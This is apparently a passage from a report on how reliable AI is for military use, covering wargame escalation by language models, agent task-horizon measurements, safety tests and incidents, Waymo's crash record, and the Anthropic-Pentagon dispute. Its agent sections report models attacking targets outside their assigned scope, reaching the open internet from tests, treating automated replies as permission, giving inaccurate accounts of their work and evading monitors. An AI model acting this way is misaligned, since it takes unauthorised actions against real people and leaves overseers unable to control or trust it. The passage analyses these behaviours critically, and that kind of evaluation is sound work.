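GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but by the rule of three, 30 games without a nuclear attack are still compatible with a rate of up to about 10 per cent of games. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks in about 7 per cent of its actions and once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

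The companies have long since replaced all five models, so these results are mainly of historical interest. But the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base still suggests that the extra training strongly affects such choices.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared national-security experts with language models in the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions. The models and experts agreed on about half of the actions. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises the study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than people. But the differences also depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or state the team's actions directly. Because the results changed with the set-up, they are a poor basis for predicting how a model will advise a real staff.

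*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models that answered in their own words. Each model's answers tended to differ from one another in meaning, not only in wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. All the models became more consistent when they had to respond to a specific incident, which leaves fewer reasonable options.

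Inconsistent plans don't prove that a model has misread an order, since two competent officers can also propose different plans. Inconsistency is stronger evidence of error when the order allows only one answer. For example, "Do not fire before 0600" and "Hold fire until 0600" mean the same thing, so a model should give the same earliest firing time for both. If it gives 0600 for one and 0530 for the other, it has made a mistake, and testers can identify it without deciding which plan is better.

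### Nuclear crises with newer models

Payne's study used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all much newer than the models in the 2024 games. Each led a nuclear-armed superpower in a crisis against another model or a copy of itself, and the 21 games lasted 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and declared an intention. Each then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the declared intention. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate an accident.

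The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Every model appears 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear threats or signals | Tactical nuclear use | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use correspond to 12, 11 and 9 appearances out of 14, too few to rank the models with any confidence. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents the simulation introduced, although the model's own choices were already extreme: a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, a figure that covers alerts and threats as well as use.

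No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. As Payne acknowledges, each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the difference.

The two studies' figures for nuclear use are not directly comparable, although they make the newer models look far more willing to use nuclear weapons than those of 2024. Rivera and colleagues give nuclear attacks as a share of all actions, whereas Payne gives the share of games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear attacks made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, an average of 1.2 per game. Payne's games also all started with a crisis between two nuclear powers. To find out whether newer models escalate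 more, researchers would have to run old and new models through the same game. They should include models released since Payne's study, because all three of his now have successors.

These nuclear attacks don't show that the models misread their instructions. Rivera and colleagues told each model that it made military and foreign-policy decisions for its country, described the country's goals and listed a nuclear attack among the available actions. Payne also offered nuclear options to models playing national leaders. Choosing one may show terrible judgement, but the prompt allowed it. An order forbidding nuclear use would better test whether models follow instructions. If a model used nuclear weapons in 12 of 14 games when the order allowed them and in none when it didn't, it would be escalatory but obedient. A model that used them about as often under both orders would be ignoring the ban.

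One of Payne's games contains a possible misreading. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 picked the expanded nuclear campaign but described its choice as tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". The models saw the options described only in words, without numbers or a ranking, so GPT-5.2 may have interpreted this one as milder than Payne intended. It could also have understood the option correctly and described it inaccurately. Either would be a problem in a headquarters, where a busy officer may read the summary and skip the details.

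### From simulated leaders to staff work

These games are a weak guide to how a supervised planning tool would behave, because the models acted without an officer who could reject their choices. Rivera and colleagues call their results an illustrative proof of concept and warn that the wording of the prompts probably affected the models' behaviour. They also think models are more likely to advise people than to act on their own authority, and that advising is safer. Giving a staff officer three ways to protect a drifting ship is a much narrower task than leading a country through a nuclear crisis. Payne's figures do not show that the software would propose a nuclear strike in 86 per cent of cases, or in any particular share of them.

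The DASH experiments are closer to supervised use, but they show why supervision may not be enough. Rivera and colleagues warn of automation bias among people who take a model's advice. In the third round of DASH, fewer than half of the options people produced under pressure were workable, and similar people would be checking the software's plans in a real operation. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, but an airman who knows little about electronic warfare may not notice that a plan uses the wrong jammer.

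First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third round, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that were good starting points. Officers must at least work through a plan they have to finish themselves, but they can approve a finished plan without reading it closely.

Better software may also make it harder for reviewers to stay alert. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the unworkable plans and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. If 70 per cent of the software's plans are workable, the reviewer rejects 185 out of 1,000, 150 of them correctly. If 97 per cent are workable, the reviewer rejects about 64, only 15 of them correctly. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second more than three in four objections are mistaken. Colleagues might start to ignore these objections, although the reviewer would still miss 15 unworkable plans.

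## Whether newer AI agents keep to their instructions

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It acts as it goes, whereas an officer can reject a planning tool's draft before anyone acts on it. Civilian testers have given the newest agents tasks with limits and counted how often the agents crossed those limits. The wargames with language models didn't include such a count. The agents in these tests worked on computer networks and software, so applying the results to military use is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for a military unit that attacks computer networks, since the work is similar, but weaker for a drone, which may run a different model within hard limits on area and time.

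### Success half the time and success nearly every time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs, and the tests use over a hundred software tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. Its 80 per cent horizon was only a little over three hours, according to a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

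The two figures come from one curve. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons of 16 and 3 hours give a *b* of about 0.83. The last three rows of the table extend the curve to higher success rates.

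| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | About 68 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 14 seconds |

If newer models shift the curve towards longer tasks without making it steeper, both horizons grow by the same factor. After one doubling they would be 32 and 6 hours, and the ratio between them would still be about five to one. The success rate on a three-hour task would rise from 80 to 88 per cent, but raising it to 99.9 per cent would take nearly ten doublings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports that task lengths in its narrow set of cyber tests have doubled every few months. At one doubling every four months, ten would take a little over three years, if the trend lasted and the curve kept its shape at success rates too high to check with eight runs per task.

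An army that wanted a weapon to fail on fewer than one mission in a thousand could not use an agent that fails on one in five. The table's last row also doesn't mean that agents are safe for decisions that take a person a few seconds, because length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. Maven's models often made mistakes with objects that a person recognises at a glance, such as lorries. The horizon also measures only whether the agent finished the task. An agent can finish by doing something its instructions forbid, or fail harmlessly by giving up.

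### The same task, run again

Two very different agents can both have an average success rate of 80 per cent. One completes the same four-fifths of tasks on every run and always fails the rest. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing any task on any run, so it completes a given task eight times in a row only 17 per cent of the time. A commander could use the first agent by keeping it away from the tasks it fails, but a successful rehearsal with the second would be little help in predicting whether it will complete the mission.

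The newest agents can be very consistent. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built to be hard to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. These are hours of machine time, so they can't be compared with METR's horizons.

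Help Net Security doesn't report how many runs there were. If there were ten, a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent. The simulation also had no human defenders, the goal was narrow, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, going from no successes to only successes between two generations is a large change in capability. The test showed little about whether the agents would respect a limit, because they were given only an objective.

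An incident in July 2026 shows how inconsistently agents can keep to limits. During a routine cyber test, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI attributed 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. If every run was equally likely to go wrong, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a 43 per cent chance of seeing no unsanctioned action.

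### Attacks outside the assigned scope

AISI then tested for this behaviour in simulations that touched no live system. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, it gave the model a security test with a defined scope and switched off the filters that normally block harmful cyber activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, against a target outside that scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, but AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5.

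The percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, although that count is a guess. If each model had 48 runs, the difference between Astra and Sol would probably not be due to chance, but Astra's true rate could be anywhere between about 18 and 43 per cent. Part of the rise may also reflect greater skill, because the figures count only completed attacks. If Sol attempted as many as Astra and failed at most of them, the two models would be equally bad at keeping to their scope. Testers would need to report attempts separately to rule this out.

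The main weakness of the results, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. This could raise or lower the rate, since a model might attack more freely when nothing appears real, or behave better when the situation looks like a test. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Military exercises have the same problem, because an agent that detects signs of an exercise may behave differently in a war.

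### A test with the opposite result

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra kept to its limits better than Sol. The company built one of these tests after its agents broke out of an internal test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The new test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its scope. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without additional safeguards, and Astra never did.

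| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: exceeded its scope on a hard or impossible task | 48% | 0% |

Both results can be right, because the situations differ. OpenAI designed its test around an incident it already knew about, and developers can fix a known failure without fixing related ones. Astra's good score may therefore not hold in situations that differ from the test. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, similarly concedes that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

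The system card also contains broader evidence of improvement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programmers, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. It also resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, up from 96.23 per cent, which is about an eighteenfold drop in failures. When users tried to override higher-priority instructions, it kept to the original instructions 99.99 per cent of the time.

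That last figure is close to what a weapon might need, and it would matter if an enemy planted false orders. But these tests measure resistance to somebody else's instructions. In AISI's simulation, nobody tried to persuade Astra to leave its scope. It did so while pursuing the task it had been given, so a score of 99.99 per cent on one test is consistent with an out-of-scope rate of 29.2 per cent on the other.

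OpenAI found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, also did worse than its predecessor, going beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. In OpenAI's measurements, newer models got worse and then better at staying within the user's intent, while in AISI's simulation they got worse twice. Neither pattern supports the assumption that a newer model follows its instructions more closely.

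### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It sometimes continued a task without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

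The reports contain no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or how strict the standard was. OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is still informative, because a company rarely has an incentive to exaggerate faults in its own product. Although the model had become worse at staying within its limits, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, stopping before a task is complete.

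Inaccurate reports from an agent are a separate danger in a headquarters. Suppose the colonel's agent fails to reach a supply depot inside its assigned area, attacks one outside it, and reports that it completed the mission as ordered. The colonel can't correct an error she doesn't know about, and anyone who later uses such reports to count misread orders will miss this one.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains on tests that resemble following a detailed order. In one, the model must apply the facts in a set of documents to a legal brief and meet every requirement in it. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

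Progress on keeping to limits was less clear. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising a test. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean the newer model behaves worse, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. That is plausible, but it rests on an expectation about the tests, not a measured decline. The published results do show that two months of further work brought no general improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

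### Why an agent crosses a limit

The limit may have been ambiguous. In the July incident AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios, so an agent could have taken the real internet to be part of its task. Researchers can test for this by stating the limit more clearly and running the task again. AISI did so in its later simulation, where the instructions said that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets outside that scope, so ambiguity can't explain every case, but it may explain many. A fall in the rate from 29.2 to 2 per cent with the clearer wording would mean that most of the problem lay in the instructions, while a fall to 25 per cent would mean that clearer orders barely help.

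Another possible cause is a training objective that rewards completing the task but doesn't penalise crossing the limit. Jain described a trade-off between completing tasks and staying within limits, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1 Astra's mixed results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because other things may have changed between the versions. Researchers could train two copies of one model, rewarding only completion in the first and, in the second, also rewarding the model for stopping to report that a task is impossible within its limits. If the second copy crossed far fewer limits, the difference in reward would be the cause. They could also compare tasks that an agent can complete within its scope with tasks that it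 can't. An agent trained mainly to finish should cross the limit mostly on the tasks it can't complete within its scope.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some of AISI's tests, Astra classed an action as out of scope in its written reasoning, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or that nothing explicitly forbade it. In these cases the model interpreted its instructions correctly but did not follow them, so clearer wording would not solve the problem.

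Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, though. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating there. If a model writes that an action is out of scope, that is good evidence that it had identified the limit, but it may also have identified the limit without writing so. Testers could instead use a separate conversation, as with the pictures of the Minab school, to ask the model whether the instructions permit the action. If it reliably answers no there but goes ahead during the task, misunderstanding probably isn't the cause.

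Astra's requests for permission are harder to classify. OpenAI says the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply on consequential decisions. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Mission command gives a lieutenant similar freedom, but she would know that it applies only inside her sector. A headquarters that sends its agents standard replies would need to make refusal the default.

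Some incidents that look like disobedience result largely from wrong input. In four incidents during cyber tests, Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic says that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe. Such incidents therefore seem to be rare, although the models may have had no occasion to cross a limit in most of those transcripts.

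### Safeguards in normal use

The out-of-scope rates were measured on models without their usual safeguards. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the kind of attack AISI observed, and OpenAI believes they would have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. The company also monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers let it use tools. The chance that an ordinary user ends up with such an attack is therefore much lower than 29.2 per cent, but nobody has published the rate for the same tasks with the safeguards on, so the size of the difference is unknown.

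A military buyer couldn't adopt these protections unchanged, because a filter that blocks cyber attacks would also block authorised ones. A military version would need a filter that recognises the limits of each order, so the problem of interpretation would recur in the filter.

Monitoring works only if there is time to intervene. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That may be soon enough for a chatbot query, but an attack drone would have finished its flight before anyone responded. Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to, and the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the newer model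 is better at this in some tests.

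## Self-driving cars as evidence on whether error rates fall

The tests of AI agents gave mixed results on whether newer models keep to their limits better, and most were run in simulations. Self-driving cars have a much larger record from real use and are the best-documented case of machine learning steering a dangerous machine among people. American operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, also publishes how far its cars drive, and police records provide a crash rate for human drivers in the same areas. No military system has a public record that combines an error count, a measure of exposure and a human baseline.

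### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes per mile with those of human drivers, counting crashes regardless of fault and excluding freeways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
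| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals treat the human rate as exact and cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo considers its mileage still too low to compare deaths separately. Nearly half of the injury crashes avoided were at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, of which Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

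The human benchmark covers everyone who drives in those areas, including drunk and tired people. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over about 25 million miles with a stricter benchmark, human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than those cars and 92 per cent fewer than the average human-driven car. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82.

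Waymo's staff produced the main comparison, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has made an independent one. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35 per cent, whereas Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes there. Both figures could be right, because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property and its data end in 2024. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on the operators' descriptions of their crashes.

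Part of the reduction in injury crashes comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed crash reports from all operators and found that 52 per cent of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger. The empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injured someone. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags are down by about as much as injury crashes.

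### Whether the rate has fallen over time

A self-driving car can be safer than human drivers without getting safer from one version to the next. Waymo's headline figures pool every software release, because splitting the miles would leave fewer crashes to compare. But an older example on the same page allows a rough split, with 34 airbag-deployment crashes in 71.1 million miles. The latest total is about 80 in 271.3 million miles, which leaves about 46 in the 200.2 million miles since.

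Waymo's crash rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, a drop of about half (95 per cent interval roughly 23 to 70 per cent). The human benchmark hardly changed, from 1.65 to 1.61, so the later streets were not much easier for human drivers. This is the strongest public evidence that later versions of the system became more reliable, but it isn't conclusive because Waymo may have changed how it counts crashes between the two editions. Better maps, different routes or more help from remote staff could also have contributed, so better models may not explain the whole fall.

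Other evidence is weaker. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a downward trend in incidents per million autonomous miles between 2020 and 2024, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.27). Its rates also divide incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

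At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate was 80 per cent below the human rate, according to a study that Jang cites. It is now 82 per cent below, which is barely a change, though the early figure covers too short a distance to be precise. Keeping the rate this low while driving 38 times as far is valuable even without a further fall.

### Cummings's four types of failure

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, draws much more pessimistic lessons from the industry. In a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026), she sorts California's 2023 self-driving car crashes into four types.

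| Type of failure | Share of crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind hits it |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | Another car knocks a pedestrian into its path |
| Missed detection | 10% | The car runs into a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but takes an unsafe path around the bicycle |

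Cummings is concerned that other vehicles hit the self-driving car from behind in half of its crashes, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. But the share of such crashes can rise even as their number falls. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and about 17 per cent of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymo has only about half as many of them per mile as the benchmark. Their share is higher because other types of crash fell much further. Self-driving cars may well brake for nothing too often, as she believes, but measuring this would require counting every such stop, including those that caused no crash.

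Cummings's main example of an unexpected event is an accident in San Francisco in late 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and knocked her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's rival. The robotaxi detected her and braked but still hit her, and she fell underneath. It then lost track of her and moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings adds that the robotaxi had predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead and sped up.

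She expects weapons to have the same problems with false detections and uncertainty. Self-driving companies discovered the two largest types of failure only on real roads, so she warns that armies which test only in simulation may miss the worst faults. She considers a ban on AI in weapons impractical because the same technology runs in household devices and aircraft route planners. She wants governments to build physical test ranges, and the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to agree on specific test protocols. Weapons move too fast for people to supervise them directly, so in her view people must certify the AI beforehand.

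Cummings also argues that generative AI, which includes language models, is unfit for weapons, but her evidence on this point is old. She takes her figure of 53 per cent accuracy in spatial reasoning from a 2023 study of image generators, and the model she names is GPT-4. Neither is strong evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Errors that came with an update or survived a repair

A software update caused one of Waymo's best-documented errors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights had stopped. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour, and some then classified themselves as being in the bus's way. The cars had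 identified the bus but prioritised the wrong one of two instructions, which is close to misreading instructions.

By 17 November 2025, Waymo had installed a fix in every affected car. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix was adequate, since most of the known incidents had happened after it. The fix was clearly incomplete, but it may still have helped. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the later incidents were spread over a year. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.5. Waymo says it has received no citations for this behaviour since March 2026.

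Even physical testing can miss an error like this one. Waymo knew of 12 citations over about seven weeks, when its cars were driving roughly two million miles a week by NHTSA's estimate. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Testers could not cover that distance on a test range, so they would have found the error only if they had thought to stage an encounter with a school bus.

Waymo's cars met new difficulties on freeways. When the company began driverless freeway rides in November 2025, one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity could be different there, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's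 recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. Seven cars made the same mistake in one day, which is the kind of shared failure that Scharre warned about in weapons.

Waymo had new software on every car by 29 June, but on 5 November three more of its cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame. California barred the company from its freeways six days later. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway service across the United States and filed two further recalls. One concerned closed lanes, where nobody had been hurt. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then had its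 view of the officer temporarily blocked.

Most of these errors would not appear in Waymo's crash comparison, because they caused no collision or happened on freeways. The crash rate on city streets could therefore fall even if the cars broke rules more often, or drove badly when the company first put them on a new kind of road.

### From city streets to weapons

Waymo can choose where its cars drive. In April 2026, one of them detected flood water on a fast road, slowed down and kept driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the company's first remedy, which used weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. An army can set similar limits for a weapon that guards a fixed site, but an advance may take the weapon into places that nobody has mapped. Maven's models reportedly performed far worse in the Philippines than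 in Afghanistan. Waymo lowers the risk of a similar drop in performance by expanding to new cities gradually.

Other road users usually try to avoid collisions too, so a self-driving car's crash rate partly reflects their help. That rate doesn't predict how a machine will perform against an enemy trying to exploit its weaknesses. If a gap between cones can draw seven cars into a closed lane in a day, an enemy who wanted that result would place cones to produce it. The defenders of Zaporizhzhia are already trying something similar with plastic sheeting around propane tanks.

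Weapons also produce far less data than self-driving cars. Waymo has about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a new version was no worse would take about 4.4 million miles without an injury crash. Waymo's fleet drove that far in a little over two weeks in late 2025, but a drone that flies 20 miles per mission would need about 220,000 missions. Unlike the cars, which return with their recordings, an attack drone usually destroys its own.

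A self-driving car can usually slow down and stop when its software is uncertain, but a drone in the last seconds of its dive has no comparable option. Pulling over isn't always safe, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian while moving to the kerb. Robotaxis can request help from remote staff, which Cummings considers so important that she denies any company operates a truly self-driving car. Waymo's crash rates are valid for its cars and remote staff together, but they are weak evidence about a drone that has lost its radio link. Decision-support software is closer to the robotaxi in this respect, because it can withhold a proposed target and ask an analyst.

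The largest difference between car crashes and military strikes is in the records they leave. A crash usually leaves a damaged car in the street, and often an injured person or another driver with a reason to complain. Even so, companies don't have to report their mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. After a strike, the attacker often controls the evidence and may dispute who the dead were, as in Gaza, or leave its inquiry unpublished, as with Minab. Without reliable counts of wrongful strikes and of the occasions when one could have happened, nobody outside the military can tell whether a newer system errs less often.

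Waymo's airbag-crash rate probably fell because the company had a bounded task, counted the miles, learned of nearly every serious crash and could change the whole fleet within two weeks. A military task could meet similar conditions. For example, software that identifies aircraft approaching one air base could log every approach, and staff could later confirm what each aircraft was. If the error rate per thousand approaches fell from one version to the next, that would be good evidence that the software had improved at that base, against the kinds of aircraft and deception it had faced.

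## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the standard of reliability

No army publishes a safety record like Waymo's, so people who disagree about whether AI is reliable enough for weapons have no shared figures. Anthropic and the Pentagon had this disagreement in public in 2026. In a January strategy, the Pentagon told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. According to Defense One (2026), this meant a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard for force in general. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already used for intelligence analysis and operational planning, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

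In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for the exception on weapons. He wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet. He didn't reject these weapons in principle, and said they may prove critical for national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

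The Pentagon's side has argued mainly about authority. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they can't use for that work is a risk to the supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reports the interview, also quotes his objection that Anthropic's terms of service rule out battlefield management, a restriction well beyond the two exceptions in Amodei's statement. Neither official argued that Claude was reliable enough to run a weapon by itself.

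On 3 March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally named Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to an April court order quoted by Reason (2026), the company's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted this. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by May the department had agreed to use models from eight other technology companies in its classified systems.

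Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one. In August, a judge in California found that the designation under the first law was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two rulings are compatible because the appeals court held that the second law doesn't require a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

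On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a supporting brief that the ruling would discourage developers from adding safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. At that point the label still applied, and Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

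### Two kinds of unreliability

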